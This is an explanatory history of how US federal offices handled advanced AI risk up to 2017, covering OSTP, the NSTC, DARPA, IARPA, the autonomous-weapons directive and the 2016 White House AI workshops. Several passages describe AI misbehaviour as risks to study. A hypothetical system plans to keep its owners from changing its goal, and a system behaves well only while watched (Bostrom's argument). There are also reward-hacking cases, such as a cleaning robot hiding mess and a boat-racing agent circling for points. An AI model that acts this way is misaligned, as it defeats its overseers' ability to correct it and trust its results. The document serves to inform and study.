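# How the US executive branch dealt with advanced AI risk before 2018

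## The offices and ideas involved

Advanced AI risk is the danger that artificial intelligence at least as capable as humans causes large-scale harm or escapes human control. In the mid-2010s, warnings about it reached the White House, the US defence department and the intelligence agencies. Officials responded with public workshops and a call for comments in the summer of 2016, two White House reports that October, and several studies for the defence and intelligence agencies in 2016 and 2017. Some of these documents came from offices with money to spend and others from bodies that could only offer an opinion, and readers can easily misjudge a document if they don't know what powers its source had.

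### What each office could do

The executive branch is the part of the US federal government that carries out the laws. It consists of the president, the president's staff in and around the White House, and the departments and agencies, which range from the Department of Defense to the Social Security Administration. Congress, which is a separate branch, passes the laws and approves federal spending.

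The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science. The Congressional Research Service (2016), which does research for Congress, explained in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* that the office's director had no direct authority over the agencies. The director also had no authority over the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget. OSTP helped set research priorities at the start of each budget round and later commented on the agencies' requests, but it did not review those requests before they reached the budget office. The president, the budget director and the Cabinet made the final choices. If OSTP's staff came to think that some risk from AI deserved study, they could tell the president and press an agency to fund the work, but they could not order the agency to do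 so.

OSTP was also small. The Congressional Research Service counted 117 people there in March 2016. Eighteen were career staff, the civil servants who stay on when a president leaves, and 56 were on loan from other agencies. Most of the rest were political appointees, visiting fellows or people on temporary assignment. OSTP's own budget was about $5.6 million a year, compared with $89.3 million for the Office of Management and Budget in 2014. Some science-policy experts wanted more career staff at OSTP to carry knowledge from one administration to the next.

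The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the body through which agencies coordinate their science policy. President Bill Clinton created it in November 1993 with *Executive Order 12881*. The president formally chairs the council and much of the Cabinet belongs to it, but it rarely met in that form. OSTP and agency staff did the work in five committees and a larger number of subcommittees, whose members were generally not Cabinet officials. The council had no appropriation of its own, so participating agencies paid for its coordination work, which cost roughly $12 million to $17 million a year between 2010 and 2013.

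The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee) was chartered in May 2016. Like other subcommittees at its level, it could find out what each agency was doing and write a report. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on it, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House report of October 2016, lists its tasks as to coordinate, to advise and to monitor the technology, which included watching for important milestones in its development (NSTC, 2016). A different subcommittee, for networking and information technology research, produced the companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (NSTC, 2016).

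Unlike OSTP, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) could pay for research. The Department of Defense directive *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013) gave the agency primary responsibility for keeping US military technology ahead of that of the country's adversaries, and told its director to sponsor high-risk research with large possible rewards. The director could sign contracts with universities and other outside organisations and award them grants. One of DARPA's AI projects had led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and its prize competitions in the 2000s had shown that cars could drive themselves. DARPA could therefore have funded research on keeping advanced AI under control, but it had no say over AI projects it did not fund.

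The intelligence agencies' counterpart is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The government modelled it on DARPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), and set it up in 2007 under the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA's *Our Mission* describes part of its purpose as helping the agencies anticipate surprises. It funds research and hands the results to the intelligence agencies, but runs no operations itself. One of its better-known programmes, described in IARPA's *About Us*, compared how well crowds and individuals forecast world events.

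Two other bodies consisted of outside experts and could only report their views. The department set up the Defense Science Board in 1956 on the advice of a commission on government organisation, according to the board's *History of the DSB*. The board advised the defence secretary and other senior defence officials on science and technology, and under its *DSB Charter* it took up subjects in response to specific tasks from the department. JASON is an independent group of scientists, mostly academics, who carry out studies for the government, often on defence and often with access to secret material.

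### Documents that bind and documents that advise

An order from the president binds the departments and agencies, and an order from the head of a department binds the people who work in it. Clinton's executive order of 1993 required every department and agency, including those without a seat on the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), to coordinate science policy through the council and to share information about their research budget requests. But the council could only recommend budgets and advise on them, so agencies did not have to follow its conclusions.

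A department's directive has a narrower reach. The defence department's directive on DARPA requires the armed services, the combatant commands and every other part of the department to assist the agency's director, but it places no duty on anyone outside the department. A regulation reaches further than either, since an agency with authority from Congress can use one to set rules that private companies must obey. The Department of Transportation regulates vehicle safety this way, and by 2016 it was working out how its rules should treat self-driving cars. None of the six bodies described above could write a regulation for companies that developed AI.

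NSTC reports and outside studies are advisory. A January report by the Defense Science Board (2017) carries a standard notice that its conclusions and recommendations do not necessarily represent the Defense Department's official position. A statement in an advisory report that agencies "should" do something looks like an instruction, but an agency could agree with it and do nothing.

Under Clinton, the NSTC issued six "review directives" that gathered information and options for the president, who drew on them for eight decisions that set new policy. The Congressional Research Service found that the council had issued nothing equivalent under George W. Bush or, as of June 2016, under Barack Obama. An NSTC report on AI in 2016 therefore had no established process for turning its recommendations into presidential orders. Its effect depended on whether the agencies, the president or Congress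 acted on it.

### The terms, and the basic worry

Narrow AI means a system that performs one kind of task, such as recognising images, translating text or playing the board game Go. The National Science and Technology Council said that narrow AI was many techniques rather than one. Each application seemed to need its own methods, which had made it infeasible to extend one solution to general intelligence. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a possible future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council defined it by what a system does, leaving aside whether the system would understand anything or have experiences.

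A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and machines quickly come to far surpass people. The council was far from certain that such explosive growth was likely or even possible, and said machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

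The basic worry about advanced AI starts with how machine learning, the approach behind most recent progress, works, and it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Developers choose an objective function, a formula that scores how desirable an outcome is, rather than writing out rules for what the system should do. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal settings to raise the score. Here, the system's "goal" means only that score, which may be a convenient stand-in for what the developers wanted.

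A hypothetical news site trains a system to choose which stories each reader sees. The owners want readers to find stories they value, but they score the system by clicks because they can count those. A weak system picks lively headlines, and the gap between the score and the owners' intention hardly matters. A more capable system fills the page with false alarms because they get the most clicks. The owners notice the damage and change the score.

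Suppose a system scored on clicks has abilities broad enough to make plans that take its owners into account. A plan in which the owners change the scoring will probably bring fewer clicks than one in which they never find out, or find out and cannot intervene, so the second plan is better by the only measure the system applies. This requires no malice or consciousness. Greater capability has made the wrong goal more harmful and has also weakened people's usual means of correcting it.

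The argument depends most on its last step, which in 2016 was the speculative one. A sceptic can accept that a system's score may not match what its programmers intended, since programmers run into this fairly often, and still doubt that any system would outmanoeuvre its operators before someone fixed the fault. The disagreement depends partly on how fast capability rises. If it rises slowly, people get many chances to notice a bad goal while the system is still weak enough to correct, but if something like an intelligence explosion happens, they may get very few.

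The control problem is the problem of how people could keep an AI system more capable than themselves doing what they intend. Value alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want. It would be one solution to the control problem, perhaps the most complete one, because a system with the right goals would have no reason to resist correction. Other approaches are meant to limit what a system can do, whatever its goals, for instance by restricting its access to the outside world or ensuring that people can switch it off.

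### AI as officials saw it in 2016

The National Science and Technology Council dated the start of the current wave of AI progress to around 2010, when large datasets, better learning methods and faster computers began to build on one another. Its main example was a yearly contest in which programs identify what is in a photograph. The best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 percent on the same measure. The council noted that the pace of improvement had surprised AI experts.

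In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Lee had won 18 world titles, according to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the field by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The advance mattered for the government's position because it came from a company, and Google did not need OSTP's permission or DARPA's money to continue. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that year that machine learning was changing how the firm did everything.

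The same systems could make odd mistakes, such as identifying, with high confidence, a particular object in an image that any person would see as random noise. So the contest result showed only that computers did better than people on one measure of one task. In a study of lymph-node images, an AI program misjudged whether cells were cancerous 7.5 percent of the time, a human pathologist 3.5 percent, and the two together 0.5 percent. Results like this made it natural to think of AI as an assistant to human experts.

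Trained systems were also difficult to inspect. A system might have hundreds of millions of adjustable settings, and although engineers could read every one, the council acknowledged that there might be too much information to interpret. This is relevant to the basic worry, since it is hard to correct a goal that nobody can find by looking inside the system.

None of this amounted to general AI. The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow systems and general ones, and noted that decades of trying to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little headway. That was a fair description of the research in 2016, but it was slightly at odds with the experts' surprise at how quickly narrow systems had improved. The main source of forecasts about general AI, a harder problem, was now people who had just underestimated progress on narrow ones.

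### Why the end of 2017

Obama's presidency ended in January 2017, and his political appointees at OSTP left with him. In August, President Donald Trump had still not named a director for the office (Congressional Research Service, 2017). By the end of the year, the new administration had had eleven months to adopt or drop its predecessor's recommendations on AI, and the studies for the defence and intelligence agencies were complete. From 2018 onwards, federal AI policy was largely the work of new bodies. The White House announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in May 2018, and Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that August.

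## 2012 to early 2016: how the question reached the government

Federal officials worked on several problems related to advanced AI risk before the White House took up AI as a subject in 2016. The defence department had rules for weapons that choose their own targets, and the intelligence agencies were paying for research on predicting new technology. The White House had also studied what can go wrong when computers help make decisions about people. Worry about superintelligence came from outside the government, mainly from philosophers, computer scientists and a few celebrities.

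### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defence, signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist.

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, although it may find candidates, rank them, time the shot and home in by itself. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if a human supervisor can stop it. The rules cover both lethal and non-lethal force, but exclude systems for cyberspace operations,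 unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Three kinds of weapons within that scope needed only the department's ordinary approval for new equipment. The first was semi-autonomous weapons, though one mounted on an unmanned vehicle could not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The second was supervised autonomous weapons that defended a manned base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The third was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

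Any other weapon needed approval twice from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

The reviewers examined the design before formal development began. It had to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon had to finish an engagement within the time its operators intended, or else stop or request instructions. The reviewers also required safeguards against failure and tampering, a plan for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

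Before the weapon was fielded, the three officials had to confirm that the finished version met these standards in realistic tests, that trained operators could understand it and switch its functions on and off, and that lawyers had completed their review. If the military need was urgent, the officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive any of these requirements except the legal review.

The testing rules applied to all the weapons the directive covered, including those that skipped the senior reviews. Testers had to try the hardware and software in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and look for unexpected behaviour in complicated environments. If anyone changed the system after its initial operational tests, testers had to check that the change had not damaged a safety feature and then examine any new operating state it created. A weapon that kept learning in the field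 would presumably have been hard to approve under this rule, since its software would keep changing.

Campaigners disagreed about what the policy meant. Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the directive looked at first glance like a stony rejection of calls for a ban and presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. He cited its instruction to commanders to use such weapons in accordance with the directive. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, wrote in *New US policy* that the directive required a human to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force unless senior officials waived the rule.

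The second reading is too generous, because the directive never said that a human must be in the loop and did not define "appropriate levels" of judgment. It also allowed supervised weapons to pick their own targets when defending a base. The line Gubrud cited restricted how commanders used autonomous weapons and did not order anyone to acquire them, although another line told commanders to include them in mission planning. The directive did not ban lethal autonomous weapons or set a goal of building them. A military service that wanted one had to get approval from three senior officials twice.

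The directive uses the phrase "loss of control" throughout. Its opening policy section refers to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who takes over the weapon. Other passages drop those words and could also cover a weapon that malfunctions. The directive's examples of what causes failures include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming and unforeseen battlefield situations, but not the control problem, in which a system works as designed and resists correction because correction would interfere with its goal. The directive also did not cover AI systems in company laboratories that were not part of a weapon.

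Governments began discussing autonomous weapons internationally in May 2014, at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs, and met again in April 2015 and April 2016. The United States took part in the meetings, which covered how much control people should keep over the use of force but had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The US defence department kept its own directive in force until replacing it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

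### Trying to predict technology

The government would want some warning if general AI were getting closer. By 2012 the defence and intelligence agencies had been funding research on technological surprise for some years, including a National Research Council committee's study of how to forecast disruptive technologies.

The first of IARPA's two approaches was SciCast, a public forecasting tournament that George Mason University announced in January 2014 in *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations*. Participants estimated probabilities for questions about science and technology, such as when someone would demonstrate a graphene nano-antenna. They could also link questions. For example, a forecast about whether Amazon would deliver parcels by drone could depend on a forecast about the aviation regulator's next ruling.

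SciCast was a prediction market, in which participants compete to move a shared estimate towards the right answer. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* explains why the agency preferred this to an ordinary poll. Averaging many people's opinions cancels out some of their biases but also dilutes the views of those who know most, while a market gives more influence to people who have been accurate. IARPA claimed that SciCast had more than 10,000 participants and over 700 questions, and that independent testing had found it up to 40 percent more accurate than existing benchmarks. The 40 percent figure is for the best result and comes from a flyer recruiting participants.

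The tournament was scheduled to run from June 2013 to June 2015, so it could score a forecast about the price of Google Glass, but not a forecast that general AI would arrive in 2040.

IARPA's other approach was to have computers read the technical literature. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* says that experts needed a great deal of time to identify emerging technologies, and that few people checked their assessments against what later happened. FUSE searched scientific papers and patents for signs that a field was forming. One sign, IARPA's director explained in AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security*, was that authors stopped spelling out an acronym, which suggested that their readers already knew the concept. The method depended on researchers publishing their work, so it would have revealed little about an advance that a company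 kept secret.

Of these studies, the most influential in the White House was probably a review of old forecasts that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed for the defence department in August 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a secondary account, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them against later events. In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council cited the review for its finding that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips".

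The comparison with a coin is not a clear one, because a forecast that some machine will exist by a particular year can be wrong in many ways, and a random guess at the date would usually have much less than a 50 percent chance of being right. New Space Economy reports that the review found forecasts in general to be more accurate than uninformed guesses. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an academic paper from the same team, tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

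Carie Mullins, who wrote the 2012 review, returned to long-range forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way. Her statistical analysis covered 423 forecasts on technology, population, energy and other subjects. The forecasts did better than uninformed guesses at every range, and those for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten.

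Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, was not persuaded that this supports long-range forecasting. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that the models of random guessing in both the 2013 paper and the 2018 study are unconvincing. It also points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 prediction that the year 2000 would have "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" could be true or false depending on what counts as a high-IQ machine.

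I would therefore not put much weight on the coin flip. The Tauri work does support the weaker claim that forecasts of technology more than ten years ahead did worse than shorter-range ones. That is a reason to doubt anyone who was sure in 2012 either that general AI would arrive by 2040 or that it wouldn't.

### Big data and the fairness agenda

The White House began to consider the everyday harms of AI through its work on data. In May 2014 the president's staff published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, which warned that companies could use large collections of personal data in ways that got around civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. The same month, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists and executives, published *Big Data and Privacy: A Technological Perspective*. PCAST concentrated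 on privacy and argued that policy should focus more on how people use data and less on how they collect it.

Suppose a bank trains a program on its past loan decisions. If its staff used to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the program may learn to do the same, even though nobody told it to consider race. Rejected applicants may have no way to find out why. The bank has made much the same mistake as the news site that scored its system by clicks, but the bank's program can cause harm without being unusually capable, and the bank can switch it off.

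In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council described its concerns about justice, fairness and accountability as the same ones the two 2014 reports had raised. It also said that its work built on three earlier administration reports on big data. Officials who cared about fairness could draw on this previous White House work and on civil rights laws that already applied to lenders and employers, whatever software those firms used.

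### The warnings from outside

Computer scientists had discussed the loss of control over AI before it became a public issue. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they thought researchers should do more to understand and verify how complex systems would behave.

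The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the opposing case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly capable system might pursue almost any aim, including a trivial one. He also argued that systems with very different aims would have similar reasons to keep themselves running, protect their goals from change and acquire resources. Similarly, a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to win an election both benefit from having money and being free to act.

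Bostrom also argued that a system that is still weak but understands its situation may have a reason to behave well while people are watching, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Good behaviour in a test would then be little evidence of how the system would act once people could no longer stop it. Directive 3000.09 relied heavily on realistic tests, which is reasonable for a missile because a missile does not change its behaviour to pass.

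Many AI researchers thought this was far too speculative to worry about. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The dispute was largely about timing. If general AI was many decades away and its builders would see it coming, there was little point in designing safeguards for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Bostrom replied that the control problem might take decades to solve, and that people would need the solution before the first superintelligence existed.

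The argument reached a much larger audience through famous supporters. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the *Independent*, a British newspaper, that experts were not taking the risks of advanced AI seriously enough. That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level.

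In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the technology's long-term effects. An open letter from the conference called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and on getting them to do what people want. It did not call for governments to regulate AI or slow it down, which probably made it easier for researchers in companies and universities to sign. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research soon afterwards. That July the institute published a separate letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

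Some of this work reached the government. The National Science and Technology Council cited the AAAI panel, the Puerto Rico conference and a survey of experts that Bostrom had co-written. It described the two meetings as attempts to predict the future of the field, although the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference called it an AI safety conference. Jason Matheny, who managed SciCast and became IARPA's director in 2015, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute. Musk told the podcast host Joe Rogan in 2018 that he had once met Obama solely to talk about AI, but he did not say when.

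These links show that some officials knew about the warnings, or at least had the chance to hear them, but not that the warnings led the White House to act in 2016. John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, began their introduction to that October's report with new markets, public benefits and machines that had overtaken people at particular tasks. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 had given the government a reason to look at AI even if no one there believed Bostrom.

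## May to July 2016: the White House workshops

On 3 May 2016, seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, OSTP announced four public workshops on AI and promised a report later in the year. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer and a computer scientist on leave from Princeton University, wrote the announcement, which Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduces. He attributed the timing to a series of research breakthroughs that had brought investment to a field with a history of slow progress.

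Felten wrote mainly about benefits, such as better diagnosis of disease and fewer road deaths. He said that AI still handled only narrow tasks and was nothing like human intelligence. His paragraph on risk mentioned jobs, safety and regulation. He came closest to the control problem when he said that AI systems can behave in surprising ways and that people increasingly relied on them to advise on decisions and operate machinery. Fortune (2016) covered the announcement the same day and added autonomous weapons to the possible harms.

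Felten may have become interested in AI safety before the AlphaGo match. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's account of the Pittsburgh workshop that was online by 2 July, says Felten conceived the workshop in 2015, the year before the match. It gives no source for this.

### The AI subcommittee

The announcement also introduced the AI subcommittee, which was to meet for the first time the following week. It was one of eleven groups under the NSTC's Committee on Technology, which Thomas Kalil of OSTP chaired, according to the White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology*. Other groups under the committee worked on nanotechnology and tissue engineering.

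Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer, was its executive secretary. The National Science and Technology Council lists seven White House offices, including the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget, as members alongside the twenty departments and agencies. DARPA and IARPA had no seats of their own, but their parent organizations, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, did.

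Felten wrote that, besides watching for milestones, the group would spend the rest of the administration trying to increase the use of AI in government services, including health, social welfare and criminal justice. The officials who were to watch for signs of general AI were therefore also promoting the technology, and they had a little over eight months before Obama left office.

### The five workshops

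The original announcement listed four workshops, in Seattle, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C. (Inside Privacy, 2016). OSTP also co-hosted a fifth in Palo Alto, California, at an international summit for entrepreneurs. Some accounts mention only four because the fifth was not in that announcement. The National Science and Technology Council listed all five in October.

| Date (2016) | Place | OSTP's co-hosts | Theme |
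|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | University of Washington; National Economic Council | AI, law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University | Technology, safety and control |
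| 7 July | New York | New York University; National Economic Council | Social and economic impacts |

The National Economic Council coordinates the president's economic policy, and the Computing Community Consortium promotes computer science research. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. By September, Felten and Lyons (2016) were describing the workshops as part of a White House "Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative".

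Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, opened the workshop there by arguing that there was ample time to deal with the long-term concerns about general AI and that people should work on issues like jobs and privacy now. In answer to a question from the audience, however, he said that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex, and that people would also do bad things with AI that worked well. Ariel Conn, who was following the series for the Future of Life Institute, the charity which organized the Puerto Rico conference, wrote in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (2016) that Etzioni's view set the tone for the rest of the event.

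Other speakers in Seattle worried about programs whose decisions nobody could inspect, and one asked who would decide that an AI system was safe enough to release. In Washington two weeks later, the speakers mostly described useful applications, such as planning patrols against poachers, but also admitted mistakes. Stephen Smith's group forgot to account for pedestrians in an early version of its software for controlling traffic lights. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, told Conn that police data are biased because officers patrol where they expect to find criminals.

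Conn thought that forgetting the pedestrians was a minor problem in 2016 but that a similar oversight in a more advanced system could put lives at risk. The case resembles the basic worry about advanced AI, because the programmers left out something that people obviously cared about. But they noticed the omission while the system was still under development, as sceptics would expect.

### Two days in Pittsburgh

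The Pittsburgh workshop was the only one with safety and control as its main subject. William Scherlis, the Carnegie Mellon professor who organised it, saw a chance to build safety into AI engineering while the practice was still taking shape, according to Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016). Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) said that many technical leaders now saw doubts about safety as the main limit on the use of AI. It gave the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. It predicted more trouble from systems that keep learning, particularly when they interact, but did not mention superintelligence.

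The meeting lasted two days, but the White House co-hosted only the second. Carnegie Mellon held its own technical workshop on 27 June. Scherlis described it as exploratory in *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop* (2016). The public workshop with OSTP followed on 28 June and had 17 speakers from government, companies and universities. Felten spoke on both days.

Most of the talks were about narrow AI in places where a failure could injure someone, such as cars and hospitals. On the first day, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had set up the AAAI's panel on the long-term future in 2008, warned about "unknown unknowns", errors caused by something the designers never included in the system's model of the world. The system cannot recognise these errors. He suggested running several models together and investigating any problem that appeared in one of them.

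The next day, Dietterich similarly distinguished between errors that a model allows for and events outside it. He also recommended creative searches for flaws, which find many faults but cannot prove that a system is safe. He said that AI researchers had not paid enough attention to safety and that this had to change.

Proving that a system is safe is difficult because it can behave in so many ways. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said engineers can either test a random sample of cases or try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. Attempts at proof often turn up dangerous cases that nobody had considered. Sarah Loos of Google warned that such proofs can take a great deal of computing.

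The speakers from DARPA and IARPA wanted AI systems that people could question. John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, ranked describing, predicting and explaining as progressively harder for AI, and said that explaining would require transparent decision-making. Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, asked for "auditability", a weaker standard that lets people check a system's decisions even if the system cannot explain them.

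Matheny listed four requirements for AI systems: verification, validation, security and control. He said intelligence agencies have to prepare for rare, high-stakes situations with little data. Machine learning does badly in these situations because it needs a lot of data. He also wanted benchmarks for progress in machine learning, which he considered important for global security, and he invited anyone, whatever their education, to send IARPA research proposals.

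### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Dario Amodei, a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, spoke on the first day about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that he and five colleagues had posted online six days earlier. The paper sets out five research problems and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system.

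Some accidents happen because the developers chose the wrong objective. A cleaning robot scored only on how quickly it cleans may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, which is a negative side effect. In reward hacking, the system raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. A robot that scores well when it detects no mess could switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who might point out a new kind of mess.

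In other cases the developers know what they want but cannot check the results often enough, a problem the paper calls scalable supervision. For example, the cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside lost phones. If its owners had to rule on every object it picked up, the robot would save them little work, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional answers.

Amodei and colleagues classed the two remaining problems as accident risks that come from how the system learns. Safe exploration means trying new things without doing serious damage. The robot may experiment with different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. For example, habits that are harmless in the office where a robot learned them may be dangerous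 on a factory floor.

None of this requires general AI, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that people did not need to invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents. By January 2017, Amodei had moved to OpenAI, and his slides for *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (2017) included a real example of reward hacking under the heading "Reward Hacking in the Wild". OpenAI researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles hitting the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

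In Pittsburgh Amodei complained that the public paid too much attention to general AI and superintelligence. But he did not dismiss the long-term concerns, which he regarded as "extreme versions of accident risk", according to the attendee's notes. He thought it was too early to work on them directly, and that anyone who wanted to deal with them should start with the safety of current systems.

The paper gave people who disagreed about superintelligence a reason to work on the same problems. A robot that hides from its owners does on a small scale what Bostrom feared a much more capable machine would do. The attendee thought the paper closely resembled much of the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had studied the control problem for years, but that mainstream researchers received it better because it used different language.

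Amodei's approach of fixing small failures is good practice if failures only become larger as systems become more capable. But it would teach engineers little about the kind of system Bostrom feared, which hides its failures until people can no longer correct them.

Earlier the same day, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute had spoken more directly about loss of control. He said that complex systems could adopt intermediate goals, and that even a slight mismatch between a system's values and people's on a single parameter could have very bad results. He wanted researchers to extend their verification methods to systems that modify themselves. Nobody asked him about any of this in the panel discussion that followed.

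### The fear of a public backlash

Some speakers cared about accidents partly because of how the public would react. Moore, talking about the next 12 to 24 months, said that AI could save many lives but that an accident might lead to a freeze on research. He expected people to give a single accident more weight than hundreds of saved lives that nobody could see. Two days after the workshop ended, Tesla disclosed that a driver had died in May while using the car's Autopilot system. No freeze on AI research followed.

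Andrew Grotto, the senior director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, compared AI with genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s. In his telling, the crops offered widespread economic and health benefits, but the public concentrated on a few health incidents, lost trust in governments and producers, and kept the crops from becoming common there. He concluded that the way officials frame risk matters and that they should never assume people will see the benefits of a new technology. He also said that a loss of public confidence would affect everyone working on AI.

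The discussion after his talk showed a weakness in the comparison. European farmers had also opposed the crops because they feared for their livelihoods. Workers who expected to lose their jobs to automation might oppose AI for the same reason, and preventing accidents would not reassure them.

Grotto's argument also gives more support to preventing near-term accidents than to work on long-term safety. An official who mainly fears a backlash will care much more about a car crash next year than about a machine that might escape human control in 2050. Such an official may even see people who warn about superintelligence as part of the problem, since they frighten the public. The attendee wrote that the strategy made sense only if worries about long-term safety were completely unfounded. That is too strong, because someone who takes superintelligence seriously also has reasons to want fewer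 accidents and continued research funding. But the aim of preventing a backlash gave officials no reason to fund work on the control problem itself.

Nobody on a panel about the government's role would say that it should regulate AI designs. The panellists preferred guidance for developers and standards for certifying systems. The audience laughed when someone asked Launchbury how to handle an arms race between countries, and whether the United States should be "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". He answered "fast and secure" and said he was not concerned. His example rather weakened that answer, because he said that secure designs for the internet had once existed but the open and flexible design was the one that took off.

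### How far participants dismissed long-term risk

The attendee was surprised that almost everyone at the Pittsburgh meeting refused to take long-term AI safety seriously. Felten thought neither "robot apocalypses" nor "mass unemployment" was likely. Claire Le Goues, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, said people should deal with the problems they already had before talking about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. A government contractor said he was glad the government wasn't worried.

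Horvitz was more careful. He called superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and said it was the reason some people had come. The audience was amused when he raised it. He said scientists should respond to the public's fears and engage with the experts who were worried, but he did not say whether he thought the worries were reasonable.

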